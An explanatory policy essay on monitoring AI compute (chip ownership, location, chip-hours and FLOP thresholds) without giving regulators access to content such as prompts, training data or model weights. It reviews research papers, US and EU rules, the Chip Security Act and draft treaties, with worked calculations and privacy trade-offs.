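# Monitoring AI Compute Without Access to Content

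## What compute monitoring is, and where content begins

Compute monitoring means collecting information about the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. "Compute" refers to both processing work and the chips that do it. In most proposals, a national agency or an international organisation (the monitoring body) would learn who holds large numbers of these chips, where the chips are and how heavily their holders use them. Governments could then tell who is building the most capable models and whether developers are following the rules or treaties that bind them. The same chips also process what people type into chatbots, along with companies' data and code, so the monitoring body has to be designed to learn about the chips without being able to read what they process.

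Today's AI models consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. In training, the developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through chips, and a program adjusts the weights a little at each step. Inference means running a model to produce outputs, which happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a workload as a computational task, meaning a specific piece of software running on a particular set of hardware. A three-month training run is a workload, and so is a service that answers users around the clock.

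Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the total for a run is a product of four things:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed reached × seconds

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and reaching 40 percent of that speed. The total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who knows only the type and number of chips and the hours, all of which appear on the bill, can calculate a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rule out anything larger without looking at the training data. To calculate the actual total, they would also need to know the 40 percent figure.

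Many developers are billed for compute because they rent it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Companies that own data centers and rent out computing power are called compute providers. Heim and colleagues also apply the term to companies that use their data centers only for their own work, so that a company cannot avoid oversight by calling its use internal.

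### Why proposals settle on chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made what is now the standard case for governments monitoring chips rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Data, algorithms and models are information, so anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. Because chips are physical objects, inspectors can count them, their holders can cut off a user's access, and capacity that one user is occupying is unavailable to others.

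People outside the industry already estimate how many AI chips exist. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a yardstick), drawing over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch had no registry to consult, so it worked from financial reports and analysts' estimates. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

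Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Production is even more concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, could build.

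The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months over a 13-year period, growing about 350 million-fold. A developer therefore needs a great many machines to build large models at the frontier.

Sastry and colleagues name several gaps in the case for monitoring compute. A small specialised model may be dangerous without using much compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Some data centers may be underground or inside other industrial sites. The gap that matters for privacy is that counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. To find out, a government has to make data center operators report how customers use the machines.

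### Metadata and content

Content is what the chips process or communicate: prompts, outputs, messages, training data, code and model weights. Metadata is all other facts about the hardware and workloads, such as owner, location, chip-hours, power draw and timing.

In a data center with 20,000 chips, for example, the metadata might include the owner's name on the power contract, a billing record showing that a single customer rented 16,000 of the chips for 90 days (about 35 million chip-hours), and a substation meter reading of about 25 megawatts. The content is in the memory of the same machines, and might include a user's chat about a divorce, medical articles that the developer is using for training, and the weights of an unreleased model. The weights count as content because they are the developer's most valuable secret and a monitoring body that held them could run the model itself,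 whereas the chat counts because it is private.

Much of the sorting follows what providers already do. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers, interviewed six of them, and grouped the records into five kinds. The last column below applies the distinction to their list.

| Kind of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Metadata or content |
|---|---|---|---|
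| Customer | name, billing address, IP address, time of access | Yes | Metadata, some of it personal |
| Billing | hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Metadata |
| Cluster | power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Metadata |
| Single machine | how busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Metadata that may expose content |
| Workload | code, data, training settings | No | Content |

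Providers typically design their systems so that they cannot inspect the workload itself, because customers would not rent the machines otherwise. The readings for single machines are a kind of telemetry, meaning measurements that a chip or facility produces about its own operation. In a footnote on these readings, Heim and colleagues concede that collecting and analysing some metadata could expose details of the customer's data.

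Some items are hard to classify as either metadata or content. An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, is a routine business record when it belongs to a company renting ten thousand chips. When it belongs to someone using a chatbot at home, it points to a household, and with a timestamp it shows when someone there was awake and asking questions. It is still metadata because it doesn't show what they asked, but most people would want to keep it from a government.

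A model's name is a small piece of content in a metadata field, because the customer wrote it. A name like "run-7" reveals nothing about the model, but "asylum-claims-triage-french" reveals its purpose, its language and probably the client. A monitoring body that only needs to tell models apart can ask for a serial number instead.

Then there are the length and timing of messages. Providers count tokens, the word fragments that language models take in and put out, because they charge by the token. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, describes usage records in providers' logs that list the number of input and output tokens for each request. A single record gives the length of one private message, but a month's total for a whole data center measures how much business it does without singling out any individual.

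The name of a data field does not determine whether the data counts as content. A law that permits the collection of "usage data" permits collecting both a monthly total and a single message, so a careful drafter would state the unit (per request, per customer or per site) and the interval for every item. US courts have had to set and then revise a similar boundary for telephone and location records.

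### Why the line matters more here than in a factory

An inspector in an AI data center might come across a stranger's medical worries, whereas one in a chemical works or a uranium enrichment plant might learn trade or state secrets. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* of December 2026. More than 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages concern health care, a figure from Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), and seven in ten of those conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. OpenAI treats this material as unusually sensitive, and its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space for health conversations with its own encryption. But encrypting stored text does not protect it while a chip is computing on it, which is when a monitoring body with access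 to the chips might see it.

A monitoring body cannot easily avoid this by watching only the companies' research machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly equally between R&D and inference for its users. Epoch AI also notes that Google splits the compute it owns among its AI laboratory, other internal work and outside cloud customers.

Heim and colleagues respond to the privacy worry by noting that their scheme concerns a small number of corporations running enormous workloads. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect natural persons and place far fewer limits on the use of data about companies. This is a good answer for training runs, at least for the record of who ran them and how large they were. It is weaker for inference, where the provider's one corporate customer serves hundreds of millions of people who have no contract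 with the provider.

Supporters of compute governance are among those who have warned about the risks of monitoring. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI when they argued for using chips to govern AI, warned that naive approaches to workload monitoring could be "potentially disastrous" and pose serious risks to privacy and human rights, because workloads may contain private or sensitive information. They thought less invasive methods were possible and recommended excluding small-scale and non-AI computing entirely. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, add that a government could use hardware monitoring built for the largest models against individuals who use such hardware for legitimate purposes.

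Some proposals monitor content on purpose, so careless design is not the only danger. The mechanisms surveyed in *Beyond Training* would produce evidence about what models generate and do, as well as the resources they consume. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) distinguishes content-based monitoring in the cloud, such as automated checks on a targeted group of users for signs of misuse, from monitoring for anomalies in computational patterns. It doubts that content-based monitoring would be legally or commercially viable at the scale required. Privacy may also determine whether a scheme is adopted at all. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that governments are more likely to adopt methods that spare law-abiding parties.

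### Three ways to keep them apart

Separation means the technical, organisational and legal measures that keep a monitoring body from accessing content. There are three basic ways to do this: never collect the content, let someone else hold it, or forbid its use.

Avoiding the collection of content is mostly an engineering task. If the monitoring body measures only power use and asks only for chip-hours, its files will contain no conversations for an official or a thief to read. But it will lose precision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Answering finer questions, such as whether a developer trained on a particular dataset, requires examining the workload itself. Heim and colleagues hope a machine can do this. Many modern chips have a trusted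 execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. A chip can also sign a statement of which software it loaded there, a process called attestation. A customer could then prove one fact about a workload to a regulator and disclose nothing else. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in production. The approach also depends on the hardware being as secure as its makers intend.

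Letting someone else hold the sensitive material requires a suitable institution. The compute provider is the obvious candidate, since it already has most of the records. In one version of the scheme Heim and colleagues sketch, the provider keeps the detailed metadata and reports to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In another, it answers when a regulator asks. Banks play a similar role in policing money laundering. The holder has to be independent of the people it reports on, which is doubtful where the developer and provider are the same firm and both gain from a false report. It also has to be able to resist government demands for the material, and companies often cannot. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.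 Asking providers to verify what is inside a workload by reading it would also expose customers' content to them, when at present they usually don't read it.

Forbidding use relies on law. The monitoring body may hold sensitive data or be able to obtain them, but statutes limit the purposes it may pursue, how long it may keep records, and which agencies it may share them with, and require a warrant for it to go further. This is the quickest of the three methods to set up, and the only one that helps once the data are already in the body's files. It is also the easiest to undo, because a legislature can amend the statute, and an official can break it unnoticed unless someone outside the body checks who has opened which file.

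A scheme can use all three at once, and the one that Heim and colleagues propose more or less does. Never collecting is the most secure of the three, but unlike the other two, it leaves no records for investigators. Heim and colleagues say that records are kept partly so that investigators can trace who built and ran a system after it has done harm.

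## Deciding what the monitoring body needs to know

It is safer for a designer to start from the questions a regulator wants answered, and to keep a question only if the answer would change what the regulator does. The designer can then look for the smallest set of facts that would answer each remaining question. A designer who starts from existing records will end up collecting most of them, because nearly every record looks useful to somebody.

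| Question | Least data that would answer it | Who has the data now | Is metadata enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the chips? | Company name, registration number, result of an ownership check | Compute provider or chip owner | Yes |
| Where are they? | Address of each site, number and type of chips there | Chip owner | Yes |
| How much compute was used? | Chip type and chip-hours per customer | Compute provider | Yes, for an upper limit |
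| Was it training or inference? | Size and layout of the cluster, hours under each heading | Provider and developer | Often, for large jobs |
| Which model was made? | A serial number, with the dates and chip-hours of its training | Developer | Only on the developer's word |
| What can the model do? | Results of tests on the model | Developer or outside testers | No |
| What do users do with it? | Prompts and outputs, or summaries of them | Company running the service | No |

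### Owners and sites

For rented chips, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to verify who their customers are, as banks already must. The requirement would cover only the few customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. The provider would record each company's name, proof of incorporation, directors and board. It would also record the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it.

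The monitoring body needs very little of the customer information a provider collects. A company name, a registration number and a note that the ownership check found no match on a sanctions list would be enough, and the home addresses could stay with the provider. Egan and Heim's design already limits reporting, since providers would report only customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. But that profile could include board members' ties to a country of concern, or large flows of data to and from one. A provider looking for those signs has to investigate people's affiliations, which goes well beyond counting chips.

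To track where compute is, the monitoring body needs only the address of each site and the number and type of chips there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that rental records miss chips that a company bought for its own use. Owners of large clusters would therefore have to register them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests also making chip vendors disclose large sales, which would help to locate more of the chips. A register covering only Europe would still leave out the roughly 75 percent of data centers outside it.

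### Counting chip-hours

Providers already know how much compute each customer rents, because they charge for it. Heim and colleagues describe billing intervals of seconds to hours for machines rented on demand, and days to months for reserved ones. A customer can give a false name or disguise its IP address, but it can hardly falsify the number of chips or the hours, since the provider allocates the machines and bills for them. It can more easily disguise power draw and network traffic by writing its program to run differently, though this usually makes the program less efficient.

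One chip rented for one hour is a chip-hour. Turning chip-hours into FLOP takes the chip's rated speed and its utilisation, meaning the share of that speed reached. An H100 is rated at about 990 TFLOP/s, or 990 trillion operations a second, for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At an assumed utilisation of 40 percent:

990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (1.43 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

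Reaching 10^26 operations would take 292 days on 10,000 chips, or 58 days on 50,000. A total of 10^26 is realistic to test for. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models above it, while the EU AI Act sets its threshold for extra duties at 10^25 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept the same calculation from developers and allow an error of 30 percent.

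The 40 percent is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20 to 60 percent.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Days on 10,000 H100s | Days on 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 million | 585 | 117 |
| 30% | 94 million | 390 | 78 |
| 40% | 70 million | 292 | 58 |
| 50% | 56 million | 234 | 47 |
| 60% | 47 million | 195 | 39 |

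A customer billed for 70 million chip-hours may therefore have done between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The rated speed is uncertain too, because an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the customer chooses the format. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the rated speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

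Heim and colleagues write that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, but with a rated speed of 990 TFLOP/s per chip, the same assumptions give about 38,000. A rule based on chip-hours has to specify each chip's rated speed in each number format, or two honest providers will report different totals for the same job.

A provider could measure utilisation with the chips' performance counters, which tally instructions, and with other tools that show how fast data move through memory. Heim and colleagues regard such readings as "essentially metadata", but they want providers' terms of service to state how the readings are collected, stored and used. Collecting them just to get one percentage does not seem worth the risk to the customer's data. The monitoring body could instead ask the developer for its average utilisation over the whole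 run. Erben and colleagues also favour averages, because some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and a log for every chip would be unwieldy.

### Warnings before the threshold

In Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours and converts it to FLOP. It issues warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer approaching the threshold must complete the identity checks, and the provider cuts off any customer that reaches it without doing so. The provider does all of this without looking at code or data.

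With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, the warnings would come at 35 million and 56 million chip-hours, or on days 29 and 47 for a customer with 50,000 chips. If that customer actually reached 60 percent, it would pass the threshold on day 39, between the two warnings. A cautious provider would assume 60 percent from the start, because missing a run would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Some customers would then face checks too early (at 20 percent utilisation, 47 million chip-hours amount to only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP), but this would only mean some extra paperwork for them.

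A running total held by the provider also discloses less to the government than regular reports would, and it can be faster. The run in the example would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s, so a monthly report might arrive after the run had finished.

Egan and Heim expected few customers to come near the threshold by accident. Orders this large usually go through a sales team, and most customers use either far less compute or far more. The number of customers covered by the scheme still depends on where the legislature sets the threshold. Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP range from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

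A customer can stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several providers, just as people began splitting their bank deposits when US law made banks report cash transactions above $10,000 a day. Catching this requires adding up each customer's use across providers, and if the monitoring body does it, the body needs records on many customers who are far below the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare records among themselves using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. That would keep the smaller customers out of government files, although US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of billing records as possible today but know-your-customer rules as only "near-term", with coordination between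 providers as the main difficulty.

### From a customer's bill to a particular model

A bill shows a customer's total compute use, which is an upper limit on any one job. Egan and Heim note that developers refine their models by trial and error, so total use may be two to four times what the training took. A customer that has used 10^26 FLOP may have trained a model with a quarter of that. It may also have trained several small models, or none, since the same cluster could run for the same hours answering users, as Heim and colleagues point out.

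An order for tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them suggests a large training run, and power and traffic readings can often help to tell training from inference. The developer has better information. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier companies probably already track their compute carefully to manage costs and plan infrastructure, and the main difficulty is sorting it by use. A monitoring body could ask for monthly totals under a few headings, such as training, experiments, internal inference and service to customers, and check that they add up to the provider's bill. This would catch a developer that left hours out, but not one that entered training hours as inference.

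Assigning compute to a particular model is harder still, because it depends on why the developer ran each job. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer of one of the largest models has to count the compute it used to generate private synthetic data for training, including data it threw away. It does not have to count compute used for failed experiments whose results it discarded, or for training a larger model that the new one learned to imitate. The chips may do much the same arithmetic in all these cases, so the monitoring body has to rely on the developer's account, filed under the model's serial number.

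The monitoring body can check that account for plausibility by estimating compute from the model's size and training data. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that this method and the chip-hour method usually agree within a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. They still recommend chip-hours as the regulator's main measure, partly because developers guard their models' design details and dataset sizes more closely than their hardware figures. The monitoring body could use the second method only in disputed cases.

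### Questions that metadata cannot answer

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which they cannot measure directly. According to Erben and colleagues, the link between the two has weakened as developers improve models by giving them more compute when they answer, or by training them on data from other models. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design and perhaps only 10^24 in another that reasons for longer or tries many answers. At 40 percent utilisation, 50,000 H100s could finish the smaller run in 14 hours without triggering a warning set at 10^26 FLOP.

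Someone has to test a model to find out what it can do, and testers need access to it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that an auditor who can inspect a model's internal workings should do better than one who sees only its inputs and outputs. Deeper access also risks exposing trade secrets and personal data. The paper treats access, data and compute as partly exchangeable, so a developer that refuses to give deeper access might offer the auditor more data and compute instead. Testers can write their own prompts, so they can test a model without reading any user messages.

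To learn what people use a model for, the monitoring body would have to read their messages or have someone else read and summarise them. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, and they concede that even a customer's stated purpose for renting chips is difficult to verify.

A monitoring body with access only to metadata can either drop both questions or leave them to a body with access to content. Dropping the question about capabilities would be a mistake, because laws set compute thresholds to pick out models for closer examination, and that serves little purpose if nobody examines them.

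In the EU, the same institution can both collect compute figures and test models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. It must keep what it learns confidential. This arrangement is convenient because officials who see a suspicious compute figure can then test the model, but it means that the separation between metadata and content depends only on rules about who may use which information.

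Testing models can be a separate job from monitoring compute. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, evaluates models before release by agreement with their developers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A monitoring body could send such an institute a short notice with the developer's name, the model's serial number and the size of the run, and the institute would confirm that it had done the test without sharing the details. But a developer could submit a less dangerous model than the one it had trained, and officials who see only chip-hours could not tell. That risk seems worth taking, since the two bodies can work on preventing such substitutions, whereas a single body used to seeing everything is unlikely to give up its access.

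The case for a second body is much weaker for monitoring users. Separation is supposed to prevent routine government access to people's conversations with chatbots, and that access is just as intrusive when a different agency has it. Investigators with a suspect can seek a warrant for that person's records, and the company running the service can enforce its own terms of use. The monitoring body would learn how much inference takes place but nothing about its purpose. Governments would miss some misuse under this design, and a legislature that chooses it should say openly that it accepts this.

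## What laws, bills and treaty drafts would collect

For about fifteen months, the United States had reporting rules close to the minimum just described. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require anyone with a very large cluster of AI chips to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at their rated speed. Developers planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report on the training, the ownership and security of the weights, and the results of safety tests, but they did not have to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

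A rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have collected more information about customers. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could aid malicious cyber activity.

Cloud companies already have most of the identity and payment records, but they cannot tell from their usage figures whether a model is good at breaking into computers. To comply with a duty that depends on this, a company would have to take the customer's word, report every large run or inspect the work itself, and a cautious company might well inspect it. Basing the duty on facts in the company's own records, such as the size of the run, would have been safer.

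The AI part of the rule lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks rest on an older order, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) still described them as a proposal in September 2025. Whether the government could demand such records without a warrant is a separate, constitutional question.

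### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act deals with where chips are rather than what they do. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June, Huizenga offered a new version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

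The amendment would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported for use in data centers. The mechanism would be a reliable way to check that nobody has diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that Commerce names. It could be an on-site inventory, a signed confirmation from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, a ping-based location check, or another method that Commerce finds convincing.

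In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The test narrows the chip's location to a circle on a map and does not reveal its street address or what it is computing.

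Commerce could require companies to report only when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of the forbidden countries, or when someone seems to have tampered with it. The government would then hear only about the few suspicious chips. But the amendment also lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current end-user of every covered chip, and demand that information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chip. This record would help investigators trace the last known holder of a missing chip, and it would also show the US government who has AI chips in other countries.

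The amendment does not require Commerce to collect content, but does not forbid it either. A clause headed "Privacy and cybersecurity" requires Commerce to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but it applies only to enhanced mechanisms that Commerce may add later, not to the ones due in the first year. A separate list appears to limit what Commerce can do. It begins "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" and covers kill switches, geofencing and mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. Read literally, this means only that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require these things. The list also mentions chips inside the United States, but the weak wording matters less there because the amendment's powers cover only exported chips.

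Some of the broader wording could lead to the collection of information about workloads. A July 2025 redraft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) listed "workload verification methods" among the subjects for Commerce to study. The 2026 amendment omits that phrase but still instructs Commerce to study any other method it thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". In the initial study, Commerce must also look for ways to tell whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip. A customer in China can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and a ping will not reveal that use. To detect it, Commerce would need at least the data center's customer records, and perhaps some knowledge of what the customer was running.

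*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 negotiators were still discussing the Act as part of the defense bill, whose final text was due in December. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act was not yet law then.

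### The dispute over chip location

The argument over the Act is about both security and privacy, which are easy to confuse. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, argued in August 2025 that back doors and kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile states. The Act does not require a kill switch, but a ping check needs software on or near the chip that answers an outside server, and attackers look for this kind of software. Congress seems to take the worry seriously, since the amendment requires Commerce to analyse whether the enhanced mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities.

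The privacy objection is about the information itself. A foreign hospital or newspaper that buys AI chips might not want to appear in an American government file, and an intelligence service could use the file to choose targets.

Supporters reply that location data reveals less than vendors already gather. This is true of the ping, since the customer and billing records that compute providers already keep reveal more than a circle 2,000 kilometres across. The government often has the declared location too. The 2025 redraft would make exporters report a chip found somewhere other than the place named in their licence application. For these chips, the ping only checks what the exporter has said, because the application already includes the place and the user.

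The reply does not answer Nvidia's objection, because harmless data can still travel over a channel that an attacker could exploit. It also does not cover the register, whose scope depends on what "end-user" means, a term the amendment does not define. If it means the company that runs the data center, the register would list a few thousand businesses at most, but if Commerce read it to include everyone who rents the chips, the register would become a list of cloud customers.

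Drafters could settle most of the privacy dispute with two sentences, one that defines the end-user as the company in physical control of the chip and one that allows a mechanism to send only the chip's identifier, the time and a signed reply. Neither sentence would make smuggling harder to detect.

Inspections could reveal more than pings because they bring people into the building. Rehman complains that the Act's on-site audits are optional and merely "periodic", so a smuggler with enough warning could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, which seems sensible. These visits need not expose content, because an auditor counting chips has to read serial numbers but does not have to log in to anything. The law would have to state this limit, which the amendment omits.

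Three broader proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, were before Congress in late 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that the SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. None is law, but if one passed along with the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would both locate chips and test models. Keeping the two jobs separate would then depend on rules between offices, as it does at the European Commission.

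### Two draft treaties

The most intrusive texts are treaty drafts meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a closely related agreement led by the United States and China. Neither is close to becoming law, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

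Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance reports of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They also require countries to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility. Every 90 days, each country would update a register of these clusters with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the connections between them. The register contains only metadata, but several other provisions require content.

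| Provision | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new agency under a council of 15 states | A technical body under the US and China |
| Training code | All of it, in advance | All of it, in advance |
| Training data | Supervised access | Part of the advance report, under supervised access |
| Model weights | Copies on request | Copies on request |
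| Re-running declared jobs | At the agency's own facility | Coordinated by the body, place left open |
| Sharing reports on training runs | Only after finding a violation | With the US and China, as a matter of course |
| Researchers | Employment status and whereabouts | Employment status |

The reporting threshold is low enough to catch fairly small organisations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation. Their definition of training includes adapting an existing model, so a group of hospitals that spent a few weeks adapting a model to its patients' notes might have to show those notes to inspectors. The drafters note that training data may contain health records, bank data and trade secrets, and they require access logs and protection against copying. Inspectors are not allowed to take data or storage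 devices out of the building. But the technical body can ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished one, and a model may have memorised some of its training data.

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to see code because training a model of a given ability takes less compute over time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. A monitoring body that saw only metadata would have to keep lowering its threshold until it was monitoring home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict the research that reduces the compute needed for training, so inspectors would read the code for each reported run and check that it used only approved techniques.

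This is a serious argument for reading code. The scope of a ban largely determines how much a monitoring body has to see, and a government that only wants to know who is training very large models doesn't need to read code. The argument for reading training data is weaker. Scher and colleagues suggest that reviewers could look through the data for signs that a developer is training a model for dangerous tasks, but testing the finished model would catch at least some of these cases without exposing private data such as medical notes.

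### Watching chips and people

For chips already in declared facilities, both drafts provide for continuous checks on site. The possible methods include cameras, power readings, devices on the chips, and re-execution, which means running a sample of the declared jobs again to check the operator's claims. *A Tentative Draft* would have the agency do this at its own facility. That would be bad for privacy, because the agency would need the code and data for each job, and perhaps the weights as well. Scher and colleagues don't specify a location, so the body could rerun the jobs inside the data center and release only the result.

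Both drafts also rightly state that the monitoring body should have the information it needs for verification without access to sensitive user data or military secrets. Unfortunately, this principle appears in a footnote to the commentary, which would not be binding. The article lets the body choose its methods and change them later. A drafter who agreed with the footnote could move the principle into the article and make it a condition for approving any new method.

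Under the 1987 arms-control treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant, but they could not go inside. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring a data center from outside, though they think the outside readings would probably have to be combined with other methods.

Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter for national security, partly because armies and intelligence agencies may not accept anything else. Their proposal doesn't make the same allowance for the sensitivity of ordinary people's data. It should, since a company serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users has at least as much to protect as many military sites. If automated checks can satisfy a rival power about a military data center, they should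 also be good enough for a commercial one.

The drafts would leave conversations with chatbots mostly unmonitored, because they aim to stop the training of new models while letting people keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues warn that controls on use would require "more invasive measures". In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. That judgement is already out of date, because models now do a growing share of the leading companies' research. By the drafters' reasoning, a treaty signed today would probably have to cover inference too, and it would need stronger limits on access to content than either draft has.

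Under Article IX of both drafts, the treaty body could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in "adjacent areas", and place auditors inside certain organisations. *A Tentative Draft* would also have it monitor these researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". Scher and colleagues dropped "and whereabouts", which is an improvement. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences, so the number of people covered depends heavily on how broadly "adjacent areas" is defined.

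The drafters cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. But the center offered people jobs, which does little to justify tracking their movements. A researcher's whereabouts are metadata in the ordinary sense, because they reveal nothing that the person wrote or said, yet many people would object more to being tracked than to having an inspector read their code. A ban on collecting content would not protect them, so the law would also have to limit the body's metadata to facts about hardware and workloads, and forbid it to keep files on individuals.

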